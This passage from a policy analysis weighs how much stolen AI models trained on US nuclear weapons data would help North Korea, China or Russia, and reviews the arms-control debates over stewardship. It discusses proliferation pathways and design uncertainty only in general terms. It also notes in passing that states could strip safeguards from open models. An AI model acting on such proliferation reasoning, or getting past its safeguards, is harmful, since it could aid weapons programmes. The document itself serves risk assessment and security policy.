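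Design was not much of a barrier either, at least on paper. In spring 1964 Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a country with limited resources could design a bomb without secret information. It gave the job to three physicists who had just finished their doctorates and allowed them only open literature and unclassified computing help. After about three person-years they had a design detailed enough for a machine shop to make. An experienced weapons designer later told them it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. It was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aeroplane or a truck.

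Nobody built the device, and the exercise assumed that the country already had plutonium and suitable factories. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the team's report, also doubted that just any three physicists could have designed it, and he placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. But a government that can run a reactor and a reprocessing plant can probably find three good physicists, and they would have sixty more years of published research to draw on.

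Stolen weights would be of little help in building a first bomb. A surrogate trained on modern American warheads would predict the behavior of a crude design poorly, because that design would fall outside the range of its training data. A language model trained on laboratory reports might still save a team some time by identifying approaches that don't work.

A model trained on the production of nuclear material could be more useful to such a state than a model of a warhead. The Department of Energy wants AI agents to devise new ways of purifying plutonium, which is closer to the hard part of building a weapon. The specialists whom Bajema and Zarka surveyed thought AI might help to optimise and troubleshoot enrichment, but saw a lack of data as one of the limits. A stolen production model could supply some of the missing knowledge, although the state would still have to build the plant.

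### Would a secret programme be harder to find?

Producing fissile material also exposes secret programmes. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that enrichment and reprocessing need large facilities or produce emissions that inspectors can detect, while a team can assemble the weapon in a small laboratory. Inspectors therefore concentrate on the material. A stolen warhead model would help with work that inspectors already struggle to detect, but it would not hide an enrichment plant.

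AI in general might tilt the balance further. To explore this, Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of a race between technologies that help states to proliferate, such as AI and 3D printing, and technologies that help others to catch them, such as satellites and better sensors. They gave each side a score that changes over time, *P*(*t*) for proliferation and *D*(*t*) for detection, and defined a Relative Advantage Index:

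RAI(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*)

They set *P* at 20 and *D* at 50 to begin with, so the index starts at −30, with detection well ahead. *P* then grows quickly at first and levels off towards a ceiling of 120. *D* rises in occasional jumps, because governments tend to improve detection only after a crisis. The chance of catching a secret programme depends on the index:

Pr(detection) = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

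This gives almost 100 per cent at the start, 55 per cent when the two sides are level and about 12 per cent once proliferation leads by ten points. The figure never falls below 10 per cent, because discovery is always possible.

Allison and Herzog then modelled six scenarios, combining three growth rates for *P* with two rates of improvement in detection. *P* initially doubles every 36 months in the "limited AI" case, every 25 months in the "disruptive" case and every 7 months in the "transformative" case. Detection either improves at its usual pace, with two modest jumps in ten years, or gets a "moonshot" of three large jumps, the first after one year. They assumed 0.05 secret attempts a year worldwide, based on about ten technically advanced states that each have a 0.5 per cent annual chance of trying.

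Every scenario also has a version with opportunism, in which up to four times as many attempts occur once proliferation is far ahead. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years.

| AI progress | Usual detection | Detection moonshot | Usual detection, with opportunism | Moonshot, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
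| Transformative | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

If *R* is the expected number of undetected attempts, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*R*). Without a moonshot, that chance ranges from 16 per cent in the mildest case to 76 per cent in the worst. The moonshot nearly removes the risk when AI progress is slow and halves it when progress is moderate, but barely helps when progress is fastest unless opportunism is included. Allison and Herzog conclude that under very fast progress, governments would do better to control the technology, including model weights, and to give states fewer reasons to want a bomb.

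The paper describes its index as "not intended as a predictive tool" but a way to organise thinking about policy. It also acknowledges that it treats attempts as independent events and leaves out alliances, rivalries and domestic politics. The index should not be read as a forecast, because its results mostly follow from its assumptions. In the transformative case, proliferation overtakes detection after about a year, and nearly 90 per cent of attempts are assumed to escape detection from then on. Nine years at 0.05 attempts a year, with 90 per cent escaping, gives 0.405, the figure in the table.

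The seven-month doubling time describes the pace of AI progress, which has if anything quickened since. That doesn't mean building centrifuges or reactors has become easier at the same rate.

A theft of weights would appear in this model as a sudden jump in *P* for one country. In the limited case with the usual detection, a jump of five points (an invented figure) would bring that country level with the detectors after about 5.5 years instead of 6.3. But the points have no units, so nobody can say what would raise *P* by five, and a model of a warhead might not raise it at all.

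Other studies suggest the same but don't measure the effect. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 specialists for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and identified a greater danger of proliferation and nuclear terrorism as one of three main risks. Their interviews suggest that new commercial technology weakens confidence that inspectors and intelligence agencies can find secret programmes. But the researchers chose not to focus on how AI might help less capable groups get a bomb.

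The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which is NNSA's nonproliferation budget request, says AI could either improve America's ability to detect proliferation or help adversaries hide it and find new routes to a weapon. It does not rank the two possibilities.

### Skills that nobody writes down

A state that has fissile material still has to turn a design into a working weapon. This requires some tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully put into words. Mackenzie and Spinardi's 1995 newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* compares it to riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few can explain. Explicit knowledge, by contrast, is anything that people can store and copy in words or symbols, according to Physics Today's *learning to build the bomb*.

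The Manhattan Project's physicists badly underestimated how much skill they would need. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that three experienced theorists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the bomb's theoretical problems. Within three years Los Alamos had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb from its spy Klaus Fuchs, but its own first bomb still took four years, slightly longer than the American one had. Yuli Khariton, who led the design team, had to justify his request for 70 people and ended up needing many times that number.

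MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who insisted that their codes had not replaced judgement. A new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and in the late 1980s the United States had only about 50 good designers. One designer tried to write a classified textbook of everything he knew, but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". Manufacturing also required designers' judgement. Those at Livermore handled 150 to 200 requests a month for each type of weapon, often to decide whether a small scratch on a part mattered.

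Some of this testimony was self-interested. MacKenzie notes that designers were fighting a ban on nuclear tests at the time and had reason to stress how much their work depended on experience. They had also spent their careers on light, efficient warheads that can fail because of small errors, whereas a basic bomb tolerates much larger ones. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

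The record of first attempts is mixed as well. Livermore's first two bombs failed in 1953, even though its staff could read everything that Los Alamos had written. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, treats this as strong evidence that documents are not enough. But Livermore had deliberately tried something new instead of copying Los Alamos. By MacKenzie's account, every other country's first test seems to have succeeded, which he concedes is evidence against a strong version of his argument. (North Korea's first test, in 2006, came later and was much weaker than a typical first bomb.)

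Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but does not stop a determined state. That fits these cases well. He cites news reports that China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982. This seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's own bomb, because its engineers still had to learn how to build one.

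This is consistent with the Nth Country Experiment, in which physicists produced a design but never had to make it work. Frank thought stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would consider understanding much harder to transfer.

### Can an AI model pass on these skills?

Unlike a blueprint, a language model trained on laboratory records can answer follow-up questions. Livermore's managers made the Nth Country physicists communicate with their supervisors only in writing, because "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" could have told them whether they were on the right track. A model trained on decades of design reviews could give a foreign team roughly this kind of feedback on every proposal it made.

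Tacit knowledge can also become explicit over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Later, manufacturers built much of that skill into a machine that any laboratory could buy. A surrogate may do something similar for weapons design by turning part of an expert's sense of which changes are safe into a program that a less experienced engineer can use.

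A model may learn some of the tacit knowledge used in design work from records, even though nobody wrote that knowledge down. Archives often contain both what a designer proposed and what happened when somebody tested it, and a model can find patterns in thousands of such pairs that no designer ever stated as a rule. Experienced designers probably acquired much of their judgement in the same way.

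The objection is much stronger for manufacturing. MacKenzie reports that in one production step, engineers tried several instruments but found none as good as the human eye for judging when a surface was clean. A model could tell a new worker to watch for a change in the surface, but the worker would still have to learn to recognize it.

The specialists interviewed for the Vienna study were sceptical that AI could replace experience. Many said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably cannot act on the answers. Bajema and Zarka accept that AI can record some expert insights and suggest ways to fix problems, and they expect the experience barrier to fall if AI controls capable robots. Allison and Herzog are more worried. They think that in the worst case, the best AI systems could match an entire weapons design team within a few years.

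Both views rest mainly on opinion and date from 2025, before the much stronger models of 2026. Nobody has published an experiment testing whether a model trained on weapons records helps a new team learn faster. The closest evidence is the frequent physics errors in the Los Alamos fusion test, which suggest a novice would need help to spot bad advice.

NNSA could answer much of this question by repeating the Nth Country Experiment in a classified laboratory. One team of young physicists would have public sources and the best commercial AI, and another would also have a model trained on weapons data. The difference between their designs would directly measure how much the model could help a thief design a weapon. The original experiment took about three person-years, so the cost would be small.

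### A state with a few simple weapons

North Korea, Pakistan and India have fissile material and people who have built bombs, but very few test results. North Korea, for example, has carried out only six nuclear tests. Such states may want warheads that are lighter, more reliable or much more powerful, which are harder to design than a first bomb. The Nth Country physicists wrote of the most powerful kind, "We see no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing."

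Tests matter this much because designers need the results to correct their codes. "No new code is used until it predicts the results of previous tests," an American designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi. Even then, designers considered a prediction good if the explosion came within 25 per cent of it. A state with only a handful of tests cannot check its codes this thoroughly, however fast its computers are.

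A stolen surrogate could partly fill the gap, because it carries some of the calibration that American designers got from their tests. If its predictions for a weapon within the surrogate's range differed from those of the state's own code, the state would have reason to suspect the code and could look for the error without exploding anything. Avoiding a test would also help the state politically, since monitoring stations around the world are likely to detect one.

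The laboratories' own measure of confidence, the ratio of margin to uncertainty, helps to show how much this might be worth. Take an untested warhead with a margin of 10 and an uncertainty of 12, both invented. The ratio is 10/12, or about 0.8, so the state cannot rely on the weapon. Now suppose that the stolen model exposes errors in the state's code and halves the uncertainty to 6, while adding an independent error of 5 of its own:

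*U* = √(6² + 5²) ≈ 7.8

The ratio rises to about 1.3, which is much better but still not comfortable. If the warhead lies outside the range of American designs, however, the model's own error might be 12 instead of 5. The total uncertainty would then be about 13.4 and the ratio about 0.75, slightly worse than before the theft. The state would not know which case applied.

American designers had a similar problem even with their own tests. A test mostly shows the combined result of everything that happened in the explosion, so several models can match it and still make different predictions for the next weapon. One designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a code sometimes gave the right answer without anyone knowing why. A foreign team using the stolen AI model's output would know even less about when to trust it.

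A surrogate trained on American simulations could replace only part of the evidence from a nuclear test. A test checks a weapon's parts and workmanship as well as its design, and the surrogate contains no information about how well another country casts metal or assembles electronics.

Even so, stolen weights seem most dangerous in the hands of a developing nuclear state. Bajema and Zarka expect AI to be of limited use to advanced nuclear states, which have already optimised their designs, and to states without access to classified data. They think it could help developing nuclear states refine their designs if those states acquired proprietary datasets. A stolen model would give a country like North Korea some of the benefit of such data. Such a country would have the skill to use the model and designs that could still be improved considerably.

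### Russia and China

Among the advanced nuclear states, China would probably gain more from a theft than Russia. Russia has the results of the Soviet Union's 715 nuclear tests, along with its own codes and experienced designers, so it would probably find an American model useful for checking its own work. China has conducted only 45 tests, so it has more to learn from American data, and it has enough test results and expertise to catch many of the model's mistakes.

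Experts interviewed for the Vienna study thought that states with strong technical teams and classified data would gain the most from using AI in weapons work. But Russia and China can get most of that gain by training models on their own records, and they can copy the general methods from published fusion research without American weights. Stolen weights would give them information specific to the US program, such as the effects of particular tests and the lessons of failed designs.

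A state that stole the weights could also learn about the American arsenal. A surrogate that predicts how a warhead performs may also predict the conditions in which it fails, which could help an adversary plan defences or judge how reliable the American deterrent is. This would harm the United States even if the thief never changed its own weapons.

According to the budget request for NNSA's nonproliferation programme, the United States must stop nuclear-armed adversaries from improving their arsenals, as well as stop other states from acquiring the bomb. By that standard, it would count as a failure if stolen weights helped Russia or China improve their weapons, even if the benefit to China was small.

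The likelihood of theft matters as much as the benefit. If North Korea would gain five times as much from a model as China but were one-tenth as likely to steal it (both figures are invented), the expected harm from theft by China would be twice as large. Theft by China could also help other states later. There is a precedent in the Chinese warhead design that eventually reached Libya through Pakistan.

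### What a state could get without stealing anything

Public information about nuclear weapons has been plentiful for decades. MacKenzie notes that by the late 1980s there was enough to fill an illustrated coffee-table book that discussed the hydrogen bomb in detail. States can also run their own simulations. Allison and Herzog point out that many of the necessary modelling tools are open source or commercially available.

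General-purpose AI in late 2026 adds a great deal to this. The best commercial models can do advanced mathematics, search the scientific literature, and write and debug large simulation programs. Their developers try to block questions about weapons, but a government could download an open model and remove its safeguards. A state with a serious weapons programme may well have this kind of help already.

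An assessment of a theft should therefore count only the extra progress the theft makes possible. Suppose a country would need ten years to develop a new warhead unaided, six with commercial AI, and five with both commercial AI and stolen weights. The theft would save the country one year. A comparison with unaided development could wrongly attribute all five years saved to the theft, when commercial AI alone would have saved four.

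The general physics in a stolen model loses value as public AI improves, because a country can get it elsewhere. Measurements from American tests keep their value because no model can deduce them and most are unpublished. The laboratories' unpublished knowledge of what failed is also hard to replace, though a capable AI might rediscover some of it through simulation.

Commercial AI could also make stolen weights easier to use. If a thief took a surrogate without its software, a good coding model might help the thief rebuild the software and work out what the unlabelled inputs mean. It could also check the surrogate's answers for violations of basic physics. This help might matter more to a country with few experienced designers than any physics the country could learn from the commercial model alone.

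Outsiders cannot tell how large the remaining gap is. NNSA's budget request includes money for experts to evaluate what the leading commercial models know about nuclear weapons, at the appropriate level of classification, but the agency has not published results for the models of late 2026. Bajema and Zarka recommend testing the relevant abilities of many models frequently, because any single assessment soon becomes outdated.

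NNSA could include its own weapons models in the same tests. If a commercial model did nearly as well as one NNSA had trained on secrets, a thief would gain little by stealing NNSA's model, but the training would also have added little for NNSA. If NNSA's model did much better, that would suggest it was valuable to both.

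## What have arms-control experts said?

Arms-control experts have written a good deal about AI and nuclear weapons, but very little about what would happen if a model trained on weapons data leaked. Most worry about AI in systems that warn of an attack or advise a president on whether to launch. Those who discuss warhead design tend to worry that the United States will design new weapons faster, which could provoke its rivals even if nothing leaks. The closest precedent for a debate about leaked models is from the 1990s, when critics argued that stockpile stewardship would itself spread weapons knowledge.

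### The 1990s debate over stewardship

The debate began in 1994, when Livermore wanted to build a giant laser, the National Ignition Facility, and arms-control and environmental groups lobbied Congress against it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Livermore’s Hope for Giant Laser Ignites Protests*, Congressman Ron Dellums tempered his support, and Congressman Pete Stark withdrew his, saying that the laser cost too much and would send the world the wrong message about nuclear weapons. The energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, told her staff to assess how the laser would affect proliferation. The laser's supporters denied that keeping the stockpile reliable contributed to proliferation at all.

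The Department of Energy's December 1995 study, *The National Ignition Facility (NIF) and the issue of nonproliferation*, concluded that the technical concerns were "manageable" and that the laser would support US nonproliferation goals. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had already called a draft of the study "inadequate" in its *Comments on The National Ignition Facility (NIF) and the Issue of Nonproliferation* (1995).

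In *Does the U.S. Science-Based Stockpile Stewardship Program Pose a Proliferation Threat?* (1998), NRDC's Christopher Paine and Matthew McKinzie extended the argument from one laser to the whole programme. They wrote that the test ban helps to stop proliferation because states that cannot test will struggle to develop efficient weapons or hydrogen bombs. Stewardship was supposed to free the United States from that constraint by simulating explosions from basic physics. But the better the laboratories became at working without tests, the more useful their methods would be to other countries that could not test.

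Arms-control experts worried less about spies than about what the laboratories would publish. Stephen Younger, who ran nuclear weapons technology at Los Alamos at the time, had argued that without test explosions, the laboratories needed another way to show the world that their weapons worked. He called presenting good research at conferences a "visible demonstration of capability". He also wanted outside scientists to review unclassified weapons research, because test explosions in Nevada could no longer settle disagreements.

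Paine and McKinzie examined how this worked in practice. At an American plasma physics conference in November 1997, weapons laboratory staff gave 60 per cent of the invited talks on laser fusion and related methods, and every talk in some of the specialist sessions. One Livermore scientist compared laser measurements with data from nuclear tests and later published the comparison. The Energy Department was also paying five universities $20 million to $30 million each over five years to develop simulation methods, and giving them unprecedented access to the weapons laboratories' supercomputers. Four of the five were simulating subjects such as jet engines and exploding stars, but the physics overlapped with that of weapons.

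They also mentioned in passing two developments that are closer to today's problem. The department was moving classified weapons codes onto dispersed networks built from commercial processors, and its sites had begun to exchange three-dimensional computer models of weapon parts over "allegedly secure networks". They quoted a 1986 book chapter in which D. B. Henderson explained why the United States restricted even descriptions of its codes. An outsider who learned which parts of a code had improved, he wrote, could infer what American designers were working on and perhaps find weaknesses they had missed. Someone with two successive versions of an AI model that a laboratory keeps retraining could look for similar clues in the places where its predictions had changed.

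JASON's *Science Based Stockpile Stewardship* (1994), written by a group under the physicist Sidney Drell, supported replacing nuclear tests with better instruments and computing. The group considered this consistent with nonproliferation, but recognised that other countries might suspect the United States of using stewardship to improve its weapons. In response, it recommended declassifying as much of the programme as possible and keeping weapons codes secret only where there were clear grounds for thinking that secrecy would prevent proliferation.

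Paine and McKinzie objected that almost no secret could pass such a test, because nobody can prove that withholding a particular fact stopped a particular country from getting the bomb. Their objection is valid and applies equally to AI, since NNSA could never show that keeping a model's weights secret had prevented a particular weapon.

One member of Drell's group, the physicist Jonathan Katz, dissented. He preferred what he called curatorship, in which the United States would keep only the skills needed to rebuild its existing weapons and let its design skills fade. He argued that if researchers doing classified and unclassified work shared a laser, knowledge would pass from one group to the other "without any technical violation of security".

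The feared spread of weapons has not visibly happened. Paine and McKinzie warned that stewardship could become as big a proliferation disaster as Atoms for Peace, the 1950s programme through which the United States promoted nuclear technology abroad. Since Pakistan's tests in May 1998, only North Korea has joined the nuclear-armed states, and there is no public evidence that it relied on published stewardship research. But Paine and McKinzie mainly predicted the spread of "latent" capabilities, meaning knowledge that a country could use later if it decided to build a weapon. Nobody can measure such knowledge, so their prediction is hard to prove right or wrong.

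Their article also shows why a leaked model would be worse than the publications that worried them. They listed the kinds of weapons-related research that different countries could do on their own. A state without nuclear weapons could do fusion experiments with lasers, for example, but could get data from past nuclear tests only by spying or from another government. A model trained on the test archive could give such a state some of that data, which open research cannot supply.

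### Comments on leaked data and models

Austin Long, a nuclear policy specialist at MIT, comes closer than most experts to addressing the question of a leaked model. His short background paper for a February 2026 roundtable appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Long thinks AI could speed up warhead design, but only for countries with plenty of data on how nuclear weapons perform. The United States has the most, so it could benefit substantially, and Russia, Britain and France might gain too. "The rich will get richer," he writes. He doubts that AI will change much about horizontal or vertical proliferation without such data and heavy investment in modelling.

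His one possible exception is China, which can afford the computers and the modelling but has far fewer test results than the United States or Russia. If it obtained such data or resumed full-scale testing, it "could potentially advance its nuclear designs very rapidly".

Long writes about data, not models trained on it, and a stolen model would give China less than the archive itself. Still, his argument implies that the value of a theft depends on how much test data it reveals, which is a good reason to worry more about a surrogate calibrated against tests than about a commercial model running on a classified computer.

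His reasoning also suggests that a country like North Korea would gain little, because it has not invested in modelling. This is less convincing for a stolen surrogate than for stolen raw test data, which are useful only to people with codes to calibrate. Much of the modelling is already done in a surrogate, so North Korea would not need to build an American-style simulation programme first, although it would still find it hard to judge when to trust the surrogate.

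A country that has carried out many nuclear tests may still want another country's results. Paine and McKinzie report that in the 1990s a Pentagon agency bought a large amount of data on Soviet nuclear tests from Russia under a detailed contract. The United States had already carried out more tests than any other country. Russia might well want an AI model trained on US test data for the same reason.

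Bahrad Sokhansanj, a former Livermore employee now at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks the Department of Energy should spend some of the Genesis Mission's resources on cybersecurity and countermeasures to keep hackers from stealing the mission's secrets and breakthroughs, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. He was talking about Genesis as a whole, and one of the dangers he had in mind was biological research that might reveal how to make a weapon.

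His advice fits weapons models at least as well, though cybersecurity would do little to stop insiders or prevent mistakes. Once a warhead model has leaked, it is hard to think of a countermeasure comparable to the vaccines a government can stockpile against a pathogen.

A few others have touched on the subject, but none of them examines the theft of a model from a weapons laboratory. Khlaaf argues that a model is mainly a representation of its training data. Bajema and Zarka think proprietary datasets could be useful to developing nuclear states, and Allison and Herzog include model weights among the things governments might control.

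Experts have probably written so little about this risk because NNSA has not confirmed that such a model exists, most of the details an outsider would need are classified, and an AI system that starts a nuclear war by mistake is easier to imagine than a foreign laboratory quietly improving a warhead. These reasons have nothing to do with how serious a leak would be, so the lack of expert commentary is not reassuring.

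### Comments on AI in the weapons complex

Herbert Lin, who studies security and technology at Stanford, regards NNSA's plans as one more step in a long history of computing. "AI is just another way of doing computers," he told Scientific American. He places uses of AI on a scale from stupid, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons, to benign, such as checking the grammar of a policy memo. He says nobody in the government is proposing to let AI launch nuclear weapons. The magazine places Genesis somewhere between the two ends. Lin also expects AI to find interesting things in the old test records that people have missed.

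Lin is right that a surrogate model continues what weapons codes have done for decades. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because weapons codes have been among the most closely guarded files in the country and Wen Ho Lee copied them anyway. A surrogate model also poses a different security problem, because a laboratory can store a general physics code separately from the secret input files but cannot separate a trained model from what it learned.

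Lin's best-known warning is that many people wrongly treat AI as "an oracle that can tell you truth". He was thinking mainly of officials who have to judge whether an attack is under way. Designers would make the same mistake if they trusted a surrogate model outside its range, as would thieves who trusted a stolen one.

The roundtable for which Long wrote his paper brought together more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. Participants identified eight ways of using AI in the nuclear enterprise, from maintenance to launch orders. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they thought research and development "may be less risky", while decision support could present extreme risks.

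That ranking makes sense if the danger is a nuclear war started by bad information or a rushed decision, because a flawed warhead design goes through years of review, while a president may have minutes to respond to a warning. Research looks worse if the danger is a leak. Research models are the most likely to contain design secrets, and NNSA cannot recall stolen weights, whereas the military can switch off a faulty decision aid. The federation's policy options include tougher testing of AI for nuclear uses and barriers to keep low-risk tools from gradually being used in high-risk roles, but they do not mention the theft of a weapons model.

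Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, who wrote the roundtable's other background paper, gives a reason to treat leaks as a smaller problem. The scientists who built the first bomb already knew that keeping any single secret would not stop other countries from making one, so governments have relied on controlling plutonium and enriched uranium. This is a good argument about countries seeking their first weapon, but it has little bearing on China or North Korea, which already have the material and want better designs.

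Other recent work focuses on command systems or commercial AI. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association warns that AI could shorten the time leaders have to think and give them misplaced confidence in its advice. He wants nuclear-armed states to commit to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and accept independent audits. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) presents a more hopeful view, suggesting that AI could strengthen human control in some settings.

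In April 2026 more than 100 experts met at Asilomar in California and produced *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (2026). The organisers, including Stephen Herzog and Allison Berke, also wrote an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (2026), which calls for a permanent forum where AI companies and outside security experts would decide together which new AI abilities need limits.

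Such a forum would suit companies, which often notice a new ability in a model first but cannot judge its military importance. NNSA has the weapons expertise it needs, but the people there who want the model also judge its dangers, and few outsiders have the clearance to check their work.

Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors the Livermore laboratory, objects to this lack of outside scrutiny. It fears that AI will speed up weapons work while public oversight stays the same or shrinks, because decisions will increasingly depend on classified data, proprietary software and model outputs that never appear in public records. In July 2026 Livermore announced that it would lead 10 Genesis projects and take part in 19 others. The group complains that the laboratory did not disclose each project's cost, which facilities the project would use, or whether it was connected to weapons.

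Tri-Valley CAREs also worries that an AI tool could miss a hazard when it summarises safety rules for work with explosives or radioactive material, though it cites no case in which this has happened. But its questions about money and facilities are reasonable, and the laboratory could answer most of them without revealing anything useful to a spy. More disclosure might even improve security, because Congress is unlikely to ask how NNSA protects models it does not know about.

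### Faster design without a leak

The main argument about vertical proliferation is that if AI helps the United States design warheads faster, Russia and China may fear weapons they cannot predict and speed up their own programmes in response, even if they steal no US secrets. American officials would then cite those programmes as a reason to move faster still.

Stewart Prager, a physicist at Princeton, and Denisse Córdova Carrizales, a doctoral student at MIT, make a version of this argument about stewardship as a whole in *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?* (2026). They do not discuss AI, but their reasoning easily extends to it. The test ban was meant to limit improvements in nuclear weapons by limiting what countries could learn. Stewardship lets the United States learn as much as it would from testing, or more, so they conclude that it breaks the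 spirit of the treaty and feeds an arms race.

They also doubt that the United States needs such precise knowledge. The laboratories typically aim for 90 per cent confidence that a warhead's explosive power will be within 10 per cent of the specified figure. They argue that no enemy would attack because it thought thousands of American warheads might be slightly less powerful than specified.

Their stronger evidence shows that the purpose of stewardship has shifted. Its 1994 strategy said that no new weapons were being designed, but the government's 2018 nuclear policy rejected a rigid commitment to "no new nuclear capabilities". Annual spending on research and technology rose from $2 billion in 2019 to a requested $4.2 billion for 2026.

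In the 1990s, *The Stockpile Stewardship Charade*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that the US stockpile stewardship programme was hiding an effort to design new weapons, and the Los Alamos Study Group thought the programme would put untested designs into the arsenal. The United States has since modified its warheads but has not fielded a wholly new one, so these critics were wrong about the timing, though they were right that the programme would preserve the ability to field one.

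*U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang, 2026), in the Arms Control Association's magazine, reports that the 2027 budget request includes $100 million for a "futures program" that appears to include three novel weapons. One is probably a bomb for destroying buried targets, and another may be a future warhead for the Navy. Congress ordered NNSA to set up a programme for developing weapons rapidly. Liang does not mention AI, and NNSA would be doing all of this without it. A rival that reacts to three new American weapons is therefore reacting mainly to a political decision, and AI contributes only whatever time it saves.

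The evidence that rivals respond to American weapons science is weaker. Prager and Córdova Carrizales point out that China is building a fusion laser at Mianyang whose experimental bay is about 50 per cent larger than Livermore's. France opened a comparable laser in 2014. These projects show that other nuclear powers want the same tools, but they might have wanted them anyway. China has few test results and cannot easily get more, so a large laser would be useful to it whatever the United States did. The laser may also help with research on fusion energy.

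Their other example is India, whose ambassador said in June 1996 that India could not accept limits on its weapons while other countries refused to give up theirs. India tested nuclear weapons two years later. But the nuclear powers' refusal to disarm is a much broader grievance than stewardship.

### Williams's "capabilities race"

NNSA administrator Williams rejects the idea that his agency is starting an arms race. In his article on Aires Tide, he writes that the United States is in a "capabilities race" with Russia and China, centred on advanced science and manufacturing. He wants to be able to produce "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons" beyond those already planned, and quickly enough to affect adversaries' decisions. He argues that rivals will see less point in developing a new weapon if they know the United States can answer it with one of its own.

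A country that builds a novel weapon usually hopes nobody can match it for a while, and the sooner others can, the less the weapon is worth. Being able to build a weapon is also less threatening than having built it. If the United States could respond quickly, it might feel safe with fewer weapons in storage.

Recent history gives Williams some support. By his account, Russia, China and North Korea improved their arsenals for almost 30 years while America "slept". If American restraint were enough to calm rivals, they should have done less to improve their arsenals in those years. Prager and Córdova Carrizales could reply that the United States was not really restrained, because it was spending billions on weapons science throughout. They would rather it had neither testing nor a programme like stewardship, and nobody has tried that since testing stopped, so the same 30 years are consistent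 with both views.

However, Williams's explanation of American behaviour is hard to reconcile with his prediction about other countries. He says the United States must build new weapons faster because its rivals have improved theirs. He gives no reason to expect that growing American capabilities would deter Russia and China from building new weapons, rather than leading them to speed up too.

The United States also cannot yet do what he describes. His evidence is Aires Tide, a test vehicle with no nuclear explosive. A rival deciding whether to build a new weapon would look at how soon the United States could produce warheads in quantity, which depends heavily on plutonium cores. The law requires NNSA to be able to make 80 cores a year by 2030, but NNSA has acknowledged since 2021 that it cannot meet that date. The Savannah River plant in South Carolina, which is to make 50 of the 80, will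 probably not be producing until well into the 2030s. In a draft environmental study published in April 2026, NNSA also considered making up to 205 a year at its two sites, according to Liang. Until production capacity increases, faster design would worry rivals but do little to help the United States respond to them.

Williams's argument also requires the United States to show what it can do, because a secret capability cannot deter anyone. Thirty years ago, Younger wanted the laboratories to impress foreign scientists at conferences for the same reason. The weights can stay secret while NNSA advertises what it achieved with them, and Williams stresses that the AI's outputs are available only to the US government. But advertising a design tool also shows foreign intelligence services that it is worth stealing. If the race is about capabilities rather than numbers of weapons, a model that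 helps to design warheads is an obvious target.

### AI and the test moratorium

Supporters of stewardship have always argued that better simulation makes nuclear testing less necessary, and the three decades without an American test support their argument. Participants in a workshop described by the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), including government officials and independent critics, widely agreed that the laboratories understand American weapons significantly better than they did in the testing era.

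The programme also mattered politically. Paine and McKinzie quote a defender of the laboratories' fusion research who recalled that the laboratory directors had told President Clinton they could manage without underground tests if they could keep doing fusion experiments. Without the directors' assurance, Clinton would have found it harder to sign the test ban. A laboratory director who trusts an AI-assisted simulation may likewise find it easier to tell a future president that testing is unnecessary.

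Maintaining old weapons never depended much on nuclear testing. Paine and McKinzie report that nuclear tests uncovered fewer than 1 per cent of the about 830 defects recorded in stockpiled weapons since 1958, and none after 1970. From then on, only 4 of 141 proposed changes to weapons in the stockpile involved a nuclear test. George Miller, a former director of Livermore, has said there were never enough tests to certify weapons across the full range of conditions. The Federation of American Scientists concluded in 2007 that the United States could maintain its existing weapons without nuclear testing even if the giant laser never worked (*FAS Nuclear Weapon Stockpile Stewardship Report Released*).

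These figures come from a period when the oldest weapon type had been in service for 33 years. Some of today's designs are older, and JASON reported in 2026 that effects of ageing have begun to appear. AI could therefore help keep the moratorium in place by making those effects easier to study. But the moratorium was already fairly secure before AI for weapons the United States has tested.

Prager and Córdova Carrizales warn that significant design changes could create pressure inside the United States to resume nuclear testing, whose main purpose before the ban was to develop new weapons. The ratio of margin to uncertainty helps explain why. In an invented example, an existing warhead has a ratio of 2.5. A new design has a margin of 6 and, because nobody has tested anything quite like it, an uncertainty of 6, so its ratio is only 1. An AI search might find a version with a margin of 9, which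 would raise the ratio to 1.5, but the uncertainty would not fall because it comes from missing evidence. A nuclear test would be the most direct way to supply that evidence.

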